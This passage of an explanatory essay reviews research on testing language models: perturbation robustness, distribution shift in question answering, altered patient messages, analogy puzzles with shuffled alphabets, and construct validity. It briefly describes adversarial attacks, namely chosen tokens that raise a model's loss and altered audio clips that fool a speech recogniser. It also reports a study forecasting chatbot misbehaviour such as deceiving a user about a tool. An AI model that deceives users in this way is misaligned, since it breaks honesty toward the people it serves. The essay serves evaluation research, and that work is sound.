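| Positions tried | Random tokens | Chosen tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| 30% | 8.52 | 11.03 |

Random tokens produced 60% to 65% of the attack's increase in loss, and choosing the tokens added the rest. The attack raised the loss more than random tokens did in all six models at both rates. The positions were random, so this comparison doesn't measure what a full attack would gain by choosing where to edit. The attack also fell short of the worst case, because trying 100 tokens at each position raised the loss further, to 11.65.

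Chan and colleagues caution that they used one source of text and two families of models, and that they compared the attack's internal effects with the control only in the smallest GPT-2, at the 30% rate. The loss also seems to include the inserted tokens, which are hard for any model to predict. If so, some of the increase in loss comes from the text becoming stranger. Loss also doesn't directly measure wrong answers.

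Two measures of the same model can disagree. At the 30% rate, keyboard typos changed the text that GPT-2 generated more than random tokens did (0.80 versus 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1), but they raised its loss less (to 7.19 versus 8.57).

### Questions about newly collected text

Researchers can also find unfamiliar text instead of creating it. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, using almost the same procedure as its creators. The first used other Wikipedia articles, to check whether years of competition on one test had inflated the scores. The others used newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews. Miller and colleagues ran over 100 existing models on the new sets and answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves.

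The last column below is the share of the variance in the models' new F1 scores that a straight-line fit to their original SQuAD scores explains:

| Source of passages | Average loss, models | Average loss, people | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia articles | 1.5 | 2.7 | 99% |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 97% |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 90% |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 89% |

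The small loss on new Wikipedia articles suggests that the models had not overfitted the old test, and that the larger losses on Reddit and Amazon came mostly from the change of text. Miller and colleagues couldn't say what about the text was responsible. Differences in the types of answer, for instance, would explain a loss of only two or three points on Reddit.

They also ran the same models on Jia and Liang's AddSent test, which adds distractors. The original SQuAD score explained 73% of the variance in AddSent scores, less than for any of the natural texts. It explained 89% of the variance on Amazon reviews, which left only 11% for any other test to explain, and some of that was sampling error. One exception was XLNet, the best model on SQuAD, which lost nearly 10 points on newspaper articles, far more than its close variants did.

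These results don't establish whether AddSent scores would have helped to predict the rest. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) examined a similar question for images. After allowing for ordinary accuracy, it found that some synthetic tests predicted performance on naturally different photographs better than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural test sets. For language models, the survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) called for more work on the connection between the two kinds of test.

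The passages in Miller and colleagues' tests were real, but paid workers wrote the questions for the study, so none came from people using a question-answering system to get answers they needed.

### Altered messages from patients

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, came closer to testing a particular use, medical advice. They took about 200 patient questions, some from Reddit and some from cancer cases written by GPT-4, and changed details that should not affect the advice. The nine changes included typos, extra spaces, capital letters, a more dramatic style, and a different gender for the patient. Four models, including GPT-4, then advised each patient. The study mainly measured whether the models recommended that the patient manage the problem at home, visit a clinician, or receive a test or other resource.

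To allow for random variation between runs, Gourabathina and colleagues reran the original messages and subtracted the changes in advice that this produced. The remaining effects on home-management advice, in percentage points, include these:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Wrongly moved towards less care |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Dramatic style | 12.9 | 5.9 |
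| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.1 |

Overall accuracy did not change, but the models more often told patients to stay at home when clinicians had judged that they needed care. A test that measured only overall accuracy would have missed this. Extra spaces also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

The result for extra spaces is the easiest to interpret because spaces carry no medical information. A more dramatic message might reasonably suggest worse symptoms, even if the researchers meant to change only its tone.

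In a second test, on 1,333 clinical cases, the models' diagnoses were about 7 points less accurate after the changes. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the model read a written case and by 7.6 in a conversation of several turns, so conversation seems to have made little difference, although Gourabathina and colleagues describe the problem as worse in conversation.

The study simulates patients using a medical chatbot. A program made the simple changes to the messages. Llama-3-8B, a small model, rewrote messages in new styles, extracted the advice from the answers, and was also one of the four models tested. Clinicians' judgements were available for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. The study can show that spacing affects advice, but not how often real patients receive worse advice because of it. Gourabathina and colleagues plan to add messages with natural variation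 and human annotation.

### Linking test scores to recorded errors

No published study seems to compare models' scores on altered inputs with the error rates recorded in a deployed system. Companies may have made such comparisons privately. Researchers often simulate deployment instead. *Pioneer Agent* (2026), for example, creates its "production traffic" by adding noise to benchmark items.

The nearest published evidence concerns misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving a user about a tool. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for OpenAI to predict how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other had the new model write the next reply in a random sample of real conversations. After release, the researchers applied the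 same automatic graders to real traffic.

When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the random sample did so 92% of the time. This is a reason for caution in using selected failures to predict ordinary use, though the prompts were not perturbations and the study measured rates of misbehaviour, not accuracy.

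For GPT-5.4, the random sample's estimates of the actual rates were no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The sample underestimated the rate of one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users wrote.

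*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking agents by predictive validity, defined as the correlation between ranks inside and outside the test sample. But the outside ranks could come from another benchmark, so a high correlation does not necessarily show that the ranks hold in use.

A direct study of perturbation scores would need at least these steps:

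1. Choose several models for one task, and record each model's clean accuracy and its loss under a fixed set of perturbations.
2. Draw a random sample of logged inputs from real users, with their mistakes left in, and have every model answer them in conditions close to the live system.
3. Have people who don't know which model wrote each answer judge whether it is wrong, and measure how often they agree.
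4. Predict each model's error rate from clean accuracy alone, then from clean accuracy and the perturbation score together, and compare the predictions on models left out of the fitting.

The simplest version of the last step is

$$e_m = a + b\,C_m + c\,P_m + \text{residual}$$

where $e_m$ is model $m$'s error rate on the logged inputs, $C_m$ its clean accuracy and $P_m$ its loss under perturbation. Suppose two models both have a clean accuracy of 90%, but one loses 2 points under typos and the other loses 12. If their error rates on real messages are 11% and 18%, the typo test has told the buyer something that clean accuracy could not. If both are 14%, it has not. Two models could differ by chance, so the study would need many more.

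It would also need models whose clean accuracy and perturbation scores aren't strongly correlated. If clean accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in the perturbation scores, as it did for consistency in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' pooled results, the standard error of $c$ would be about 3.6 times ($1/\sqrt{1-0.924}$) as large as with uncorrelated scores. Choosing models with similar clean accuracy but very different losses under perturbation would make the test's own contribution much easier to measure.

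## What a failure or a pass allows one to conclude

Researchers use these tests to predict error rates and to decide whether a model has a particular ability. They can draw conclusions of very different strength from a single wrong answer.

Here is an invented puzzle. It lists an alphabet in which "b" and "u" have swapped places, so "b" comes straight after "t". If "r s t" changes to "r s b", what should "c d e" change to? Most people would probably answer "c d f", taking the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one". If a model answers something else, one might claim any of the following:

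| Claim | What else one needs to know |
|---|---|
| This puzzle defeats this model | That "c d f" is the right answer, that the scorer read the output correctly, and that the model fails again on a rerun |
| Such puzzles often defeat it | The failure rate on a random sample from a stated set of puzzles |
| The model can't reason by analogy | That nothing else the puzzle requires, such as finding a letter in a list, caused the failures |
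| Models of this type can't reason by analogy | A proof from their design, or failures that persist across sizes, training data and prompts |

A test result can be good evidence for one claim but weak evidence for another. Carlini and Wagner's altered clips made DeepSpeech produce wrong transcriptions, but background noise will almost never cause the same failure. A model can also have a high failure rate despite having the ability being tested. Llama 3.1 8B scored below chance on some altered prompts in *Brittlebench*, probably because many of its outputs contained no answer that the scorer could read.

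Showing that a whole type of model can't have an ability requires an argument from its design. Decomposable Attention, for example, ignores word order, so no amount of training will enable it to identify who did what. Without such an argument, the conclusion rests on repeated failures, and a single success by a model of the same type would refute it.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists face a similar problem with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows their distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats without support. They may drop the toys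 only because they can't control their hands well.

A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence about his abilities than his failure to speak.

Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, with examples from image recognition:

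- **Give the machine human limits.** Researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of several image classifiers, then altered a photograph of a cat until the classifiers answered "dog". The altered cat also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** Classifiers confidently label some meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. When people had to choose from the classifier's own list of labels, they agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
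- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks below a certain size, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but researchers had picked the patches to suit people. With patches picked to suit networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly too.

Language tests also limit the answers a model can give. A model that must label two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral has no label for cases where the answer depends on whether the sentences describe the same event.

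Lampinen's work on language models concerns giving people and models comparable instructions and practice. If people see a practice question first and the model doesn't, the two have taken different tests. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* also cites a finding by Hu and Frank that a task's secondary demands can hide what a model can do.

Firestone accepts that some failures reflect a missing ability. Nine convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers, scored at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. For one such problem, people needed only six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. The task offered people and networks the same two answers, and even ducklings can do something similar, so Firestone concludes that these networks lacked the ability.

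Some researchers have suggested that visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of a network send information back to earlier ones. Others went further and wrote of a "fundamental inability" in networks that pass information only forwards. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) dispute that feedback is required. They argue that even if adding feedback is sufficient to make a network succeed, it may not be necessary, because another network may succeed without it.

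### The case for taking failures at face value

One can excuse almost any failure by proposing another constraint on performance. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) offers a reason to take failures more seriously. It tests models on "counterfactual" tasks, which change the usual conditions but require the same general procedure. A model that has learned the general procedure should do about as well on these tasks, so a drop suggests that it relied on something specific to the usual conditions. GPT-4 and three other models beat chance on most of the altered tasks, but the paper concludes that their success on the ordinary versions depended at least partly on behaviour that doesn't transfer.

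On this view, an ability that disappears when someone reorders a list isn't the ability people care about. We wouldn't say a child can add if they can do it only on one familiar worksheet.

Which view to take depends on what one needs to know. A clinic that uses a model to answer patients needs it to work on the messages they send, and hidden competence doesn't help if the model fails on them. Hidden competence matters more to someone estimating what users could get out of the same model with a better prompt or an extra tool, because a small change might bring it out.

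Whether a model passes or fails, its performance should be compared with what people actually do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a bias called anthropofabulation, in which critics judge a machine against an inflated view of human ability.

### Analogies in unfamiliar alphabets

Researchers have long disagreed about puzzles like the one above. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 students on letter puzzles that used the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. From this and other tests, the researchers concluded that the model seemed to have learned to reason by analogy. Hodel and West replied in *Response* (2023) that the methods couldn't establish this. When Hodel and West shuffled the alphabet, GPT-3 did much worse than people.

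Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and listed the new alphabet in the prompt. Some puzzles also had one or more complications, such as a target written backwards or with every letter doubled. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets:

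| Complications | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

The row for three complications leaves out the symbol alphabets, as does GPT-3's figure for one complication.

On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply, especially with symbols. But people found the harder puzzles difficult in any alphabet, and on puzzles with one complication, their accuracy also fell substantially when symbols replaced the letters. The claim that changing the alphabet lowers models' accuracy but not people's therefore holds clearly only for the simplest puzzles.

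Lewis and Mitchell found a similar contrast with grids of digits that follow a pattern and have one cell missing. When the missing cell was always at the bottom right, GPT-4 scored 81.0% and people scored 71.5%. When it could be anywhere, GPT-4 scored 47.7% and people scored 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's scores or people's.

This drop might reflect a constraint on performance. A language model writes text in order, so a missing cell at the bottom right is the next thing to write. If the gap is in the middle, the model has to use what comes after it and answer out of sequence. GPT-4 understood the format, since it correctly located the gap in all nine positions of one test grid.

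In a third test, the task was to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a given story. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first but only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% either way. GPT-4's average was higher, at 86%, but its answers depended on the order of the stories, which shouldn't matter.

### What a programming tool changed

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) responded to Hodel and West, and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a model has to convert the letters of a shuffled alphabet into positions in the list, which requires counting, and that language models are known to count badly. They gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running code, which it typically used for counting without being told to. GPT-4 performed about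 as well as people on a shuffled alphabet with the tool, and significantly worse without it.

The sample was small, with 60 puzzles that used steps of one place in the alphabet and 60 that used steps of two. GPT-4 with the tool got 67% of the first set and 50% of the second right, as calculated from the published error counts. One type of puzzle supports the counting explanation particularly well. GPT-4 got only one of these ten puzzles right, and it was the only one for which the model used code to measure the size of the step.

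GPT-4's errors also resembled people's. Of its 50 wrong answers, 23 (46%) followed a valid but less abstract rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters instead of sorting the sequence. Lewis and Mitchell had reported that 39% of human errors did the same.

But the two versions of GPT-4 also differed in how much reasoning they wrote out. The prompt for the version without the tool asked for only the answer, while the version with the tool usually wrote out its reasoning at length. There was no control in which GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning without using code, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from counting with code and how much from the written reasoning.

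Lewis and Mitchell reject the premise that these puzzles require counting. To solve one, they argue, you don't need to know that "b" is the sixth letter of the shuffled alphabet, only which letter comes next. When they asked GPT-4 for the next or previous letter directly, it was right at least 97% of the time. If a puzzle needed four such steps and GPT-4 did each one that reliably, it would solve

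$$0.97^4 \approx 89\%$$

of them. It solved 45% of the simplest puzzles. That figure includes other kinds of puzzle, such as sorting, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. The calculation also assumes that each step is as reliable within a puzzle as on its own. That is doubtful when the model has to do all the steps without writing anything down, and Lewis and Mitchell's prompts left no room for written reasoning.

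Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave analogy problems to newer models, 62 adults and 42 children aged seven to nine. The children scored 62% with the Latin alphabet and 67% with a list of symbols, while GPT-4o dropped from 85% to 48% and Claude 3.5 from 68% to 46%. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring items about equally well in both lists, so not knowing the order can't explain its drop. It might explain Llama 3.1's drop, since that model did badly with symbols both at the analogies and at naming neighbouring items. The researchers limited each answer to ten tokens, which left the models little room to reason.

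Checking each letter of an answer separately can show more precisely what a model fails to do. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a Gemma model was given two examples of a rule that replaces the first of three letters with the one before it in the alphabet. The model got the unchanged third letter right every time, but the changed first letter only 23.6% of the time. It could evidently copy letters but not reliably apply the change.

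In their reply, Webb and colleagues refuted the claim that GPT-4 can't solve puzzles in a shuffled alphabet under any conditions. They did not show that it can solve them reliably without help, and they grant that people don't need to write code to count. The two sides still disagree about whether the code supplied a minor secondary skill or did part of the reasoning. Once code has turned unfamiliar letters into 5, 6, 7, 8, the model only has to continue a familiar sequence. Lewis and Mitchell point out that the code helped less with sorting and repairing sequences, where numbers are less useful, and that Webb and colleagues didn't try it on symbols. Difficulty with counting also doesn't obviously explain why moving the gap in a grid hurt GPT-4's performance so much. Neither side tested models trained to reason at length before answering.

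### Old failures and current models

Results like these are often still cited after newer models have replaced the ones tested. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) names the three GPT models that Lewis and Mitchell tested, but states in the present tense that "language models perform significantly worse" after small variations. A reader could easily mistake this for a finding about the models of 2026.

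Bowman calls this problem underclaiming, meaning implying that the best current systems are significantly less capable than they are. His main example is Jia and Liang's work on distracting sentences. A 2020 paper by Linzen cited it to support a claim about "current deep learning systems", although newer models had already done much better on the same test.

Part of the problem is that researchers study old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pre-trained models from the analysis track of NAACL 2021, a major conference on language processing. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Ten papers is a small sample, and a similar check of a conference later that year found a median delay of two years. Even a two-year delay can matter a great deal. On one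 test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a very similar design, scored 96%.

Bowman accepts that good analysis takes time and that researchers may need an older model to reproduce an earlier result. He asks only that anyone who reports a failure make clear what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He doesn't propose the same rule for successes, because developers try to keep successes in the next generation of models and remove failures.

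Underclaiming can also make real warnings less credible. A company that finds a model useful has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings that it is biased. Bowman also argues that society can't prepare for the effects of powerful systems if experts play down what those systems can do.

He grants that overclaiming is also a danger, since hype can encourage companies to deploy systems recklessly where mistakes do serious harm. One of his examples is a 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity. Both errors are possible with the letter puzzles, because GPT-3's scores with the ordinary alphabet don't show a general ability to reason by analogy, and its scores with shuffled alphabets don't show that language models lack that ability.

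### No failures in 300 trials

Passing a test is also easy to overinterpret. Suppose a tester draws 300 altered inputs at random and the model gets them all right. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a model passes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ trials without a failure, the limit is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials. A single failure in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

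The confidence level matters when a buyer tests many models and picks one that passed. If 20 models each fail 1% of the time, on average about one of them will pass all 300 trials.

The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. A perfect score on light typos in English sets no limit on failures in Russian or with heavier typos. The trials also have to be independent, and sentences built from the same template may not be.

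The calculation also doesn't limit the failures that a search could find. Suppose each of the 300 items has a million permitted variants, and the model fails on exactly one variant of each. Its average failure rate is one in a million, so a random test with one variant per item has a 99.97% chance of finding no failures. But the model's worst-case accuracy is zero, and an attacker who can find those variants will succeed on every item.

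### Training on the test's own changes

If developers train a model on the kind of change that a test uses, its score may rise without the model gaining any wider ability. Training reinforces whatever reduces errors on the training examples, and a narrow rule can do that as well as a general one.

Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles use 28 shuffled alphabets, each with 25 pairs of neighbouring letters, so there are at most 700 pairs. A model trained on the published puzzles could memorise these pairs and always give the next letter correctly in those alphabets, but fail on a 29th. The reading comprehension models that learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage had learned the same kind of shortcut.

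Hodel and West published their puzzles before GPT-4's training cutoff, so the puzzles might have been in its training data. To check for this, Webb and colleagues made new puzzles with a different shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with the programming tool did almost as well on them. This is good evidence that GPT-4 had not simply memorised the first alphabet, though it could still have been trained on other shuffled alphabets.

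A stronger check is to hold back whole kinds of items from training and test the model on those, as McCoy and colleagues did with HANS. For example, a developer who trained a model on next-letter puzzles could test it on sorting puzzles or on puzzles that use symbols.

### Whether the test measures what it names

A model can pass a test on new changes and still lack the ability that the test is named after. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, 32.4% included a comparison with people,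 and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately.

Robustness is also a broad concept, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of such concepts separately. For example, a single label such as "robust" would hide that Whisper large ranks differently under everyday noise and optimised noise.

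Bean and colleagues' advice on secondary skills is similar to Firestone's. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a specific output format, which a model may get wrong even if it knows the answer. They recommend testing skills like formatting separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell's questions about the next letter served a similar purpose.

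The choice of items can also make a pass misleading. AIME, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a high score wouldn't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

One can also check a test by comparing its scores with those of other tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. A benchmark has convergent validity if its scores agree with those on tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't simply follow scores on tests of other abilities. A typo test would lack discriminant validity if its scores simply followed accuracy on unaltered text.
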